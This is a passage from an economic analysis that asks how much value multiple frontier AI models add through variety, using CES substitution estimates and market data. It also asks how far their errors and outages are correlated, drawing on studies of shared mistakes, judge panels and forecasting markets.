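An elasticity of σ = 4 thus corresponds to a spread of 1/3. Nobody in this population wants a mixture of models, and σ is as low as 4 only because people disagree about which model is best.

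The average gain from more models is also the same in both cases, but it is distributed differently. If σ = 4 and everyone splits their spending among all the models, adding a fifth model makes every user 7.7% better off, because each moves 20% of their spending to it. If each person uses only one model, 20% of users switch to the new one and gain as much, on average, as they would from a 45% larger budget, while the other 80% gain nothing.

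If a company finds that each employee uses only one model, it therefore can't conclude that they would be just as well off if they all had to use the same one. A regulator also can't tell from total sales whether a new model would help everyone a little or a few people a lot.

Most users are probably in between, with a favorite model and one or two others. Witajewski-Baltvilks analyzes this case and finds that how much sales respond to price depends on both how readily individuals switch and how much their tastes differ. For example, every user might have a personal σ of 10 but a strong favorite, so that the average dollar goes to a model that receives two-thirds of its user's budget. A 1% price increase would then reduce a model's sales by only about 4% (10 − 9 × 2/3).

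The logit result requires tastes for different models to be independent. If the fifth model is a near-copy of Claude, the people who like it best already have Claude, so almost nobody gains, but the formula would still put the gain at 7.7%. Economists can allow for overlapping tastes, but Thisse and Ushchev (2016) note in *Monopolistic competition without apology* that this makes the market outcome hard to work out. Dixit and Stiglitz called it "a restrictive assumption" to treat all products in a group alike, since some pairs are naturally closer substitutes than others.

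### Near neighbors and costly search

The economist Nicholas Kaldor had made a similar objection to Chamberlin's theory in 1935. He argued that a firm competes mainly with the products most like its own, however many others are on the market. Location models build on this idea by placing products in a space of characteristics and having each person buy the one nearest to what they want.

In the simplest version, users' ideal models are spread evenly around a circle with a circumference of 1. Suppose mismatch costs users $500 billion a year times their average distance from the nearest model. With n evenly spaced models, that distance is 1/(4n). If creating a model costs $5 billion, the best number of models is five, with $25 billion spent on creating them and $25 billion lost to mismatch. But competition between neighbors lets each firm earn $500 billion/n² above its running costs, so firms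 keep entering until there are ten. The total cost is then $62.5 billion. The market also produces ten models in the CES example with σ = 4, but there ten is the ideal number.

Stiglitz finds that the market provides too few products when they differ in many characteristics, because each firm then has more close rivals. A firm on a circle has two neighbors, while one in three dimensions has six. A firm with more neighbors loses more customers when it raises its price, so margins are thinner and fewer firms can cover their fixed costs. If a buyer's loss grows with distance raised to the power α, there are too few firms when the number of characteristics exceeds 2(1 + α).

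Location and CES models can also give the same results. According to Thisse and Ushchev, this requires every product to be equally far from every other and to compete directly with all of them, which is possible if n products differ in n − 1 characteristics. Four AI models would need to differ in three characteristics, and ten in nine. The CES assumption is therefore easier to defend for the small number of frontier AI models than for a market with hundreds of products, provided the AI models are about equally different from one another.

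Search costs can also make products seem less substitutable than they are. When buyers don't know what else is available, a price cut attracts only those who hear about it, so firms have market power even if their products are nearly identical. A law firm might keep paying for one AI model after a price increase because it has never tested another. In sales data, it would look the same as a firm that needs that model's particular strengths. An economist would estimate a low σ, and the CES formula would assign a high value to variety because the law firm lacked information.

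In Salop and Stiglitz's work, search costs can make an extra product harmful, so they are one reason ν might be lower than 1/(σ − 1). Stiglitz adds that easier access to information normally helps buyers by improving matches and lowering prices, although in theory it can also increase firms' market power.

### Business stealing

Even a perfect measure of what buyers gain from a new model would not show whether society should want it, because some of the model's sales come at the expense of existing models, an effect called business stealing. In 1976 Michael Spence weighed this effect against the benefit that an entrant provides but can't charge for. When products are identical, only business stealing remains, and N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston later showed that free entry then tends to produce too many firms.

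The tenth model in the σ = 4 example shows how the two effects cancel under CES. It earns $20 billion. A product's revenue under CES is always a fraction ρ of the benefit it provides, here three-quarters, so the model is worth about $26.7 billion to its users. Creating it takes $5 billion of resources, and running it takes $15 billion. If society had spent that $20 billion on running the other nine models more, users would have received extra service priced at $26.7 billion, because the price is four-thirds of the running cost. The $6.7 billion of benefit that the entrant can't charge for therefore equals the amount by which the value of that forgone service exceeds its cost.

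The result depends on the ratio of price to running cost being equal to the ratio of benefit to revenue. The first ratio can be calculated from observed margins, but the second can't. With the same margins, if revenue were 60% of benefit, the tenth model would be worth $33.3 billion and the market would have too few models. At 90%, it would be worth $22.2 billion and the market would have too many.

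Thisse and Ushchev show that CES is the only form of additive preferences (those in which the benefits of separate products add up) that makes the two ratios equal at every level of use. Under other preferences, whether the market has too many or too few firms can depend on details that can't be inferred from purchases. To support their presumption that markets have too few firms, Dixit and Stiglitz gave an example in which using an amount x of a product gives a benefit of (k + mx)^j, where j is between 0 and 1. If k is positive, buyers get a benefit of k^j from a product they don't use. Subtracting k^j, so that unused products are worth nothing, doesn't change how buyers divide their money within the group, but the market then has too many firms instead of too few.

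Thisse and Ushchev prove something similar for homothetic preferences, under which a richer buyer purchases the same mix of products as a poorer one, but more of each. For any such preferences, adding a factor that depends only on n can make the market's number of products exactly right without changing any purchase. This reverses Benassy's method. Matsuyama, in *Homothetic Non-CES Demand Systems with Applications to Monopolistic Competition*, also uses separate measures of substitutability and love of variety to determine whether a market has too much or too little variety.

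Neither measure includes effects on people outside the market. Witajewski-Baltvilks gives an example from green technology. People in rural areas have no use for better trams, but some might replace a more polluting car with one that runs on biofuel. A wider range of clean vehicles can reduce emissions, which benefits even people who don't buy one.

### What σ can still support

Looking back in 2017, Stiglitz wrote that "one has to be very careful about making welfare statements" with the framework, mainly because profits have no fixed relationship to the benefit buyers receive beyond what they pay. He was more wary of proofs that a market is efficient than of findings that it is inefficient, which may identify another problem worth studying.

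Stiglitz still defended the model as a starting point, much as economists use the theory of perfect competition to learn which conditions an efficient market requires. Brakman and Heijdra argue that Chamberlin's theory failed to catch on in the 1930s largely because economists found it unworkable, and that the Dixit–Stiglitz version succeeded because it kept his main ideas in an easy-to-use form. ν is also harder to estimate than σ, because estimating ν requires information about how well off buyers are. Matsuyama and Ushchev note that most empirical estimates of love of variety assume CES.

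A rough estimate is sometimes enough to decide whether another model is worth creating. With $200 billion of resources and four existing models, a fifth that costs $5 billion to create must raise V by at least 2.9% to be worthwhile. It does so under the translog (3.4%), CES (7.7%) and the mixture of σ = 2 and σ = 6 (14%). If nine models were already on sale and the measured σ were still 4, a tenth would have to raise V by 3.3%. It would do so under CES (3.6%) and the mixture (6.5%) but not under the translog (1.7%), so the decision would depend on which function the economist chose.

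Measuring the gain directly would avoid this choice. Matsuyama and Ushchev mention productivity growth data as a possible source, since firms that gain access to more varieties of an input should produce more from the same spending. For AI, a large company could randomly give some teams access to four models and others access to five, with the same budget and prices, and compare the work they finish. The result would include the time teams lose testing and choosing models, but would miss effects on other companies.

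A weaker form of Premise 1 holds. Buyers gain from distinct products if they like mixtures or have different tastes. σ is evidence of how large that gain is, as long as the products are about equally different from one another and buyers know what is on offer. Converting σ into a dollar value requires a further assumption about tastes that sales data can't confirm. An official who used the CES formula to justify spending $5 billion on a tenth model would be relying mainly on that assumption.

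## Whether frontier AI models are varieties in this sense

To apply the factor n^(1/(σ − 1)) to AI, one has to decide what n counts. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) puts eight developers at the frontier of quality and price, up from two developers three years earlier. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 651 models from 85 developers that had appeared on OpenRouter by December 2025. If σ were 4, eight varieties would make buyers twice as well off as one variety would, and 651 would make them almost nine times as well off.

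The formula can't show whether frontier AI models are varieties in this sense, because it gives a near-copy the same value as any other model. A better test is whether anyone would be worse off having to use just one of two equally priced models for everything.

### What counts as one model

The easiest case is an open model that many companies run and sell access to. It counts as one variety even if it has more than 20 hosts, as some models do, because the answers and mistakes all come from the same model. A customer can still have good reasons to prefer one host, since Demirer and colleagues found that hosts of the same model often differ widely in speed and price.

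Two sizes of model from one developer are harder to classify. At the same price, nearly everyone would choose the larger one unless they needed speed, so the smaller one is useful mainly because it is cheaper. Economists call this vertical differentiation. In horizontal differentiation, buyers disagree about which product is better even at the same price. Love of variety concerns the horizontal kind, and one developer can sell a full range of sizes anyway.

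Whether a fine-tuned copy (an existing model trained further on narrower material) is a new variety depends on what the training changed. A copy that correctly answers tax questions the original gets wrong is a new variety to an accountant, but one with only a new name and a friendlier greeting hardly counts.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, treat every released version as a separate product because its weights never change after release. This suits their aim of measuring how fast a model loses value. Using weekly OpenRouter data from 2024 to 2026, they found that a frontier version's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96% in a year. The capability that a developer carries into its next versions loses value more slowly, at roughly 40% to 50% a year. A developer's whole line of models is therefore the better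 unit for choosing between one model and many, so n is much closer to 8 than to 651.

The last case is one model with two personalities. OpenAI lets users make ChatGPT warmer or have it use fewer emoji. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) treats each such setting as a separate model in the company's range. That is reasonable from the user's point of view, but it weakens the argument for having many frontier models, because one developer can then supply dozens of varieties without paying the fixed cost of a second model.

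### Different models for different work

Buyers choose different models for different jobs. OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests into twelve uses, including programming, translation and role-play. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in all twelve. In late 2025, Google's models led in just over half of them. Programmers had mostly preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1.

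Buyers' choices were much more concentrated within a single use than across the whole platform. The Herfindahl index was between 3,000 and 5,000 in programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 in translation. Models seem to have specialties, and people who do the same kind of work tend to agree on which model is best for it.

Some of this specialization is vertical. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for help getting web pages to rank higher in search results, but only $0.17 for translation, where they used much less capable models. Translators benefit from having a cheap model, but it could come from the same company that makes the expensive one.

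Price and test scores don't fully explain which models buyers choose, however. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Either the tests miss real differences in quality, or buyers also care about things such as privacy, customer support and brand.

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a supervised research paper from New York University's business school, Lisk (2026) found that open and proprietary models form two fairly separate groups. Lisk combined 53 models into 20 products by company and price tier and followed their use for 27 weeks. When one product's price rose by 1%, use of another product in the same group rose by an average of 0.126%, compared with 0.008% for a product in the other group. The increase was about 15 times as large within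 a group as across groups (95% confidence interval 10 to 49).

The CES function does not allow for such groups, but they affect how much another model is worth. If σ is 9 within each group and 3 between the groups, four proprietary models are worth 19% more to buyers than one, while two proprietary and two open models are worth 54% more. The number of models is therefore not enough to determine their value.

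It is less clear how many models each customer needs. Demirer and colleagues also studied records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their use to one model, which suggests that they were mainly trying out the others. This doesn't rule out love of variety, since firms can have different favorites. Azure also sold mostly OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm that used GPT there and Claude elsewhere would have appeared to use only one model.

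*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found more mixing of models among applications that buy through OpenRouter. Two popular programming tools, Cline and Roo Code, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most but also made heavy use of Gemini 2.5 Pro and others. But an application has many users, and each user could still be sticking to one model.

In 2026 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, using only the OpenRouter data. Its abstract still includes the finding that no model dominates across uses, but no longer mentions firms' use of several models or the price elasticities reported in the 2025 version.

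### Where a new model's users come from

If the CES function described this market, a new model would take the same fraction of sales from every existing one. Fradkin tested something close to this by tracking daily use of models around three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped sharply, while use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama showed no obvious change. Google's fast and cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly overtook its likely competitors without visibly reducing the use of any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious loss elsewhere, although it was at first available only as a free version with usage limits.

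Fradkin concludes that models differ horizontally as well as vertically. A new Claude replaces the old Claude, while a new Gemini mostly serves previously unmet demand. But OpenRouter's traffic grew about fivefold during the three-month study, so a model's use could stay level even if a competitor took most of the new business.

Over longer periods, users look much less loyal. Zhang and colleagues estimate that newer versions from other developers take four-fifths of the revenue share that a frontier version loses, while later versions from its own developer take between a tenth and a third, depending on the assumptions. The typical frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before, even though its share had collapsed, because the market had grown about twelvefold. Existing customers may therefore have stayed while new spending went to better models.

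How fast this decline happens depends on the task. A frontier version's share of programming halves in nine weeks, while its share of role-play takes seven months to halve. Its share of translation doesn't fall at all, probably because older models already translate well enough. Role-play users care a lot about a model's voice, so they have more reason to stay with a favorite when a more capable model appears.

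### Style, and the model that can take instructions

Sales depend on habit, brand and price as well as on how good the answers are. Blind comparisons on the website Arena remove the first three influences, because users don't know which models they are comparing. They see two answers and vote for the better one or reject both.

Caoui used about 85,000 of these votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay. This surplus rose by 38% between July 2024 and July 2025 for people who choose the best model for each prompt, and by 54% for people who stay with one company. The absolute gains were similar (1.75 and 1.83 on the study's scale), but the percentage was higher for loyal users because they started from a lower level. If a user's benefit in 2024 was worth $98 a month, as a survey suggested, the increase was worth $37 to $53 a month.

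Better capability accounts for 61% of the increase for people who choose a model for each prompt, and 58% for those who don't. The rest comes from changes in style. Some of these, such as longer answers, pleased users on almost every kind of prompt. Neither figure measures love of variety. Caoui's more relevant finding is that users largely agreed on the value of capability but disagreed about length, emoji, bold type and tables. The models also differed in these ways. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in 30% to 40% of their answers, while Anthropic's models almost never used them.

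In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) measured what such differences are worth. They estimated people's tastes from about 115,000 Arena votes, collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts, and simulated 1,000 users. Their benchmark was always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten on average. A program that picked among the ten answers knowing only the prompt would win 54% of votes against this benchmark, where 50% would mean no improvement. A program that also knew the user's tastes would win 65%.

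Even if each user had to stay with one model, 53% would be better off with a model other than the one that suits the average user. So a close score on a leaderboard, like the 52% that Korinek and Vipra reported, doesn't show that two models are interchangeable.

But ten models also give the program ten answers to choose from. When Fradkin and colleagues had Gemini answer each prompt ten times and let the program choose among those answers, the program achieved about two-thirds of the gain. The remaining third is worth about as much to an average user as raising an answer's accuracy score from 7 to 10 out of 10. This benefit depends on seeing all the answers first. When the program had to choose a model in advance, as most people do, it won only 53% or 54% of the time.

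One model can also imitate much of the variety. When Fradkin and colleagues described the user's tastes to Gemini in the prompt, its answers beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time. On the same 100 prompts, choosing among all ten models won 65% of the time. Caoui argued that training largely fixes a model's style and that instructions can change it only within limits. These limits seem fairly loose for format and tone, but this depends on the estimated tastes being right, because Fradkin and colleagues predicted the votes instead of collecting new ones. A liking or dislike for links alone accounts for 42% of the gain from these instructions.

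Using more than one model still helps. Choosing among ordinary and instructed answers from six models won 77% of the time, though part of that improvement again comes from having more answers to choose from. Additional models probably help most by adding abilities, because a prompt can ask for shorter paragraphs but can't supply a skill the model never learned. Holding general knowledge constant, Caoui found that users preferred models with high coding scores for mathematics and programming but often liked them less for writing and conversation.

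### Putting an estimate into the formula

We could use an elasticity from one of these studies to calculate the value of variety. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is 1.11, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by 1.11%. If σ were 1.1, the exponent 1/(σ − 1) would be 10, and four models would be worth about a million (4^10) times as much as one.

A company that spends $1 million a year on four models would then need to spend $1 trillion a year to do as well with one. Companies don't behave as if this were true. Half of the firms on Azure used a single model, and most of the others barely used a second.

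Demirer and colleagues also based the estimate on day-to-day comparisons between hosts of the same open model, not between different models, so that differences in model quality would not distort the result. If 1.11 were σ, four hosts running the same model would be worth about 300,000 times as much as one, and each could profitably charge ten times its running cost despite competing with the others.

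Other studies do compare models, but their estimates are even lower. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found almost no relationship between a model's price and its use.

| Source | What it compares | Extra use from a 1% lower price | Value of four models if this were σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model | 1.11% | 300,000 times one |
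| Lisk | Companies' products, by price tier | 0.78% | No valid answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Versions of models | 0.69% | No valid answer |
| *State of AI* | All models | 0.05–0.07% | No valid answer |

The last three have no valid answer because the formula applies only when ρ is above zero, and therefore σ above 1. (Lisk's paper also reports a "sigma" of 0.78, but that is a different quantity, which measures how closely products within a group compete.)

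The formula is extremely sensitive in this range. The 95% confidence interval around 1.11 runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. At the upper end, four models would be worth 13 times as much as one, and at the lower end the formula doesn't apply.

All four estimates are probably far below σ. Better models tend to cost more and sell more, so comparisons between models understate how sensitive buyers are to price. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity rises from 0.55 to 1.08 once they account for differences between models. Prices also change too rarely to provide much evidence. In Lisk's data, changes in the prices of individual models make up only 0.02% of all price variation, which is why Lisk combined models into larger products. The resulting elasticity depends heavily on the assumed size of the market. It rises from 0.78 to 1.10 if the whole market is assumed to be 1.5 times OpenRouter's traffic instead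 of 2 times.

A company that has built its software around one model doesn't test the alternatives every week. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that only some buyers reconsider in any given week, so the response to a price change builds up gradually. A measurement taken soon after the change captures only the first part of the response.

Having few sellers lowers the measured response further, because a large seller's price cut also lowers the average price of AI. Under CES, if s is the seller's share of spending and η (eta) is the elasticity of demand for AI as a whole, the seller's own elasticity is

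σ(1 − s) + ηs

Suppose σ is 10, buyers spend a fixed amount on AI (so η = 1), and a seller has 55% of the market, as Anthropic did in 2026 according to Menlo Ventures. The seller then faces a demand elasticity of about 5. If only a fifth of customers reconsider their choice during the study period, the measured elasticity is about 1. A market with a σ of 10 can therefore produce an estimate close to Demirer and colleagues', even though four models in that market are worth only 17% more than one.

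### How large the gain could be

Changes in quality offer another way to estimate σ, because models improve much more often than their prices change. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability falls by 71% a year, so a version whose price and quality stay the same becomes about 3.4 times as expensive relative to the alternatives over its first year. It keeps about 4% of its initial revenue share. Under CES, these two changes imply a σ of about 3.6, which would make four equally good models worth 70% more than one.

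This calculation is rough. It values capability at market prices, though buyers might value it more or less, and it attributes the whole loss of share to better value elsewhere, though new competitors would reduce each version's share anyway. It also relies on the link between substitutability and the value of variety that Benassy called arbitrary.

The Arena studies measure benefits more directly and suggest a much smaller gain. Caoui's $98 a month corresponds to 4.6 units of benefit, or about $21 per unit. Fradkin and colleagues use a similar scale, on which choosing among ten models adds 0.81 units, which is 0.27 more than choosing among ten answers from Gemini adds. At $21 per unit, those gains are worth about $17 and $6 a month. The total benefit was roughly $135 a month in mid-2025, so ten models would be worth 4% to 13% more than one. The formula gives the same result if σ is between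 about 20 and 56, and four models would then be worth roughly 3% to 8% more than one.

These figures come from chat with models that are now more than a year old. Models could differ more in ability on programming projects that take hours or days, and blind votes on single answers would miss those differences. On the other hand, the figures assume that someone can see every answer before choosing, and they don't subtract the gains one model could achieve with better instructions.

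The formula assumes equally good models, so differences in overall quality reduce the gain further. Suppose three models join a leader but each gives users 20% less benefit per dollar. At σ = 10, they raise V by only 4%, compared with 17% if all four were equally good. At σ = 4, they raise it by 36% instead of 59%. Low substitutability makes a weaker model more useful, since some people will still prefer it.

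Frontier models are therefore varieties in Dixit and Stiglitz's sense, but they are unequal, and a single model can provide some of the differences between them. For everyday chat, having four models instead of one could plausibly bring a gain of 3% to 8%. The gain could be larger for demanding and varied professional work, with 70% as a generous upper limit. In the earlier example, where society has $200 billion to spend and each model costs $5 billion to create, going from one model to four is worthwhile only if it raises V by more than 8.3%. Love of variety might justify that expense for programmers and researchers, but even the top of the range for everyday chat is just below 8.3%.

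## What correlated failure is, and how much of it AI models show

The gains estimated so far are all gains in fit and don't include insurance. A second model provides insurance only if it is right when the first is wrong, or still running when the first is down. The CES index doesn't account for how often that happens.

### Measuring how far failures coincide

Suppose that each of two models fails with probability p. A failure can be a wrong answer, a missed flaw or an outage, as long as it means the same thing for both. If the failures are independent, both models fail with probability p². The failure correlation r measures how far the true figure exceeds this:

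probability that both fail = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The models fail together only by chance when r is 0, and when r is 1 the formula reduces to p, so whenever one model fails, the other does too. If each model fails 10% of the time, both fail in 1% of cases at r = 0, 3.7% at r = 0.3 and 10% at r = 1. For errors that have a size, such as an estimate that is 20% too high, r is the ordinary correlation between the sizes of the two models' errors.

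With three or more models, r for each pair is not quite enough, and we need an assumption about the whole group. The simplest is that in a fraction r of cases all the models share a single draw, so that they all fail or all succeed, and that in the remaining cases each fails independently. Then

probability that all n fail = r × p + (1 − r) × pⁿ

For two models this gives the same result as the first formula, so r means the same thing in both. In the earlier example of three models that each miss one flaw in ten, all three miss the same flaw about 31 times in 1,000 if r is 0.3, and once in 1,000 if r is 0. Adding more models would hardly help, because it shrinks pⁿ but leaves r × p unchanged. At r = 0.3, a hundred models would still all miss the flaw in 3% of cases.

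Other users average several models' estimates, and they need to know how well the errors cancel. Let each model's error have variance v. The sum of n errors then has a variance of nv from the models individually, plus n(n − 1)rv from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

An average of m independent models has a variance of v/m. The two are equal if

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

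This is the effective number of independent models. For three models, it is 3 at r = 0, 1.9 at r = 0.3 and 1 at r = 1. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.3 it never exceeds about 3.3.

The effective number describes averages and can overstate protection against total failure. At r = 0.3, three models are equivalent to nearly two independent ones. But under the shared-draw assumption, all three fail together in 3.1% of cases, whereas two independent models would both fail in 1%.

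### Separate teams, same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. It stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering because N versions cost about N times as much as one, but language models have made code so cheap that people are trying it again. The method depends on separate teams making different mistakes.

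In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

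Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and other programmers forgot one of these cases. The same faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

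The failure counts imply an average r of only about 0.02, which by the effective-number formula makes the 27 programs equivalent to about 18 independent ones. Yet pairs of programs failed together roughly 36 times as often as independent pairs would have. When failures are rare, even a tiny r makes r × p many times larger than p². A seemingly negligible r can therefore matter a great deal for the rare failures that worry people most.

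Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what it did. They concluded only that engineers who assumed independent failures would expect more reliability than they got. The experiment used short programs and one problem, and they did not claim it proved the method useless.

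Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains how such overlap can arise with no contact between the teams. Let θ (theta) be the share of all the programs that teams might write which would fail on a particular input. The overall failure rate p is the average of θ across inputs. Two separately written programs both fail on a given input with probability θ², so across all inputs

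probability that both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

This equals p² only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than they would by chance, and r is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p).

The chance that every model in a large group fails depends heavily on why their failures coincide. Suppose one question in ten is hard and 55% of models get it wrong, while only 5% get each of the others wrong. Every model then fails 10% of the time, and any two fail together 3.25% of the time, which makes r 0.25 even without any copying. Ten such models would all fail about once in 4,000 questions, because each still has a 45% chance of answering a hard question correctly. Under the shared-draw assumption, with the same p and r, all ten would fail once in 40 questions.

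### What AI models share

Knight and Leveson's students shared little more than a specification and a general education, but AI developers have much more in common, starting with the text their models learn from. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, much of it from the public internet, and then trains it further to follow instructions and give answers people like.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the stage at which a model's answers become repetitive. They gave a base model about a thousand training examples, including some metaphors that taught it only the format. Asked for a metaphor about time, the model settled on a river. When they added a single training example in which time is a sandwich, 48% of its metaphors about time were still rivers. The sandwich took hold only after five to seven repetitions. Later training therefore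 mostly revealed and strengthened habits that the base model already had. A river is a good metaphor for time, so this is evidence of sameness, not of error. But models trained on much the same text could easily pick up the same misconceptions this way.

Training methods add to this. In preference training, which developers commonly use, a model sees pairs of answers and learns to produce the kind that people or another model preferred. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared open models before and after this step. Preference training raised r between copies of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Because the experiment compared copies, it doesn't show that preference training also makes different companies' models more alike, though the training might do so if the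 people rating answers have similar tastes.

Copying is a more direct route to correlated failure. According to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), developers of open models routinely train them on the outputs of a few frontier models, and exploitable weaknesses may pass to the new models. The same copying keeps the market open to followers because it is a cheap way to imitate the leaders.

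Models that share no training can still fail at the same time if they depend on the same infrastructure. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Even someone who paid for both as a precaution could lose access to both, while an open model running on a company's own computers could have kept working.

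A pair of models therefore has one r for outages and another for wrong answers. Two hosts of the same open model, for example, can have a low r for outages and a high r for wrong answers. Companies can lower the r for outages by using separate networks and data centers, without anyone training a new model.

### How often models are wrong together

The largest study of shared wrong answers is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 349 models that answered about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models that answered about 14,000 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures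 were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. So did accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed, which is a bad sign for the diversity of frontier models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

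The 60% measures how similar two models' mistakes are when both make one. It doesn't measure how often that happens, so it is not a value of r. Most of the models were also well behind today's best.

*FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on classifying passages from financial documents, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were the most accurate of the proprietary ones. Each got 35 of 483 passages wrong, including 27 that both got wrong. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only two or three. This makes r about 0.75, and the two models together are worth 1.1 independent ones. Some of the overlap may come from ambiguous passages or doubtful labels, since a correct answer counts as wrong if the label is mistaken. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models, so some weaker models were right where both of these were wrong.

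Tests in other fields suggest the same. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one was right. The vote fell short partly because the best model has only one vote among many weaker ones.

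*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. At that level, combining thirty models is equivalent to combining 1.65 models with independent errors. Errors were not noticeably more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families.

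Many developers now use panels of models to grade other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested such a panel, made up of nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges said whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average r was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The comparable number for human annotators was 5.8. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

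Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and read their verdicts from both their internal activity and their answers. On one internal measure, r was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and on another internal measure that share rose slightly. In the first formula, joint failure depends on p² as well as on r, and differences in accuracy between models outweighed the drop in r. So a more accurate checker from the same family can be safer than a less accurate one from a different company.

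*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) suggests that high correlation is not inevitable among leading models. It scored how far models' answers deviated from what they should have been on 62 tasks. Eight of the models were almost interchangeable, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two that did best, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12 with each other. This runs against Kim and colleagues' finding that better models are more alike, though 62 tasks is a small sample.

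### Forecasts and markets

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes, such as whether an event would happen by a certain date. The average r between pairs of models was 0.77, so the three were worth about 1.2 independent models. The result didn't change when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026.

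The way Spiro measures error is a bigger problem. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, and every model faces the same outcome. Two people who independently picked every probability at random between 0 and 1 would therefore have correlated errors. If half the questions turned out "yes", the shared outcome would contribute a variance of 1/4 to each person's error and the random picks 1/12, so their r would be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75. An r of 0.77 is thus close to what random guessing would produce. Spiro compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if earlier researchers measured errors in the same way. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. That is better evidence of a common fault, and averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias.

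Begin and colleagues built small prediction markets in which AI agents bet on which of two answers was true, so that the final price expressed the group's belief. Ten copies of one Llama model had an r of 0.70 and were worth 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy working alone, which was right 70.2% of the time. Increasing the number of copies to 40 didn't help. Across four families of small models, r was 0.40, so ten agents would be worth 2.2 independent forecasters.

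Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered r from 0.60 to 0.44. Copies of one model with good instructions were therefore almost as independent as several different models, just as one model with good instructions produced most of the variety in style. But the questions came from a test full of popular misconceptions, which probably made every r higher than it would be on ordinary questions.

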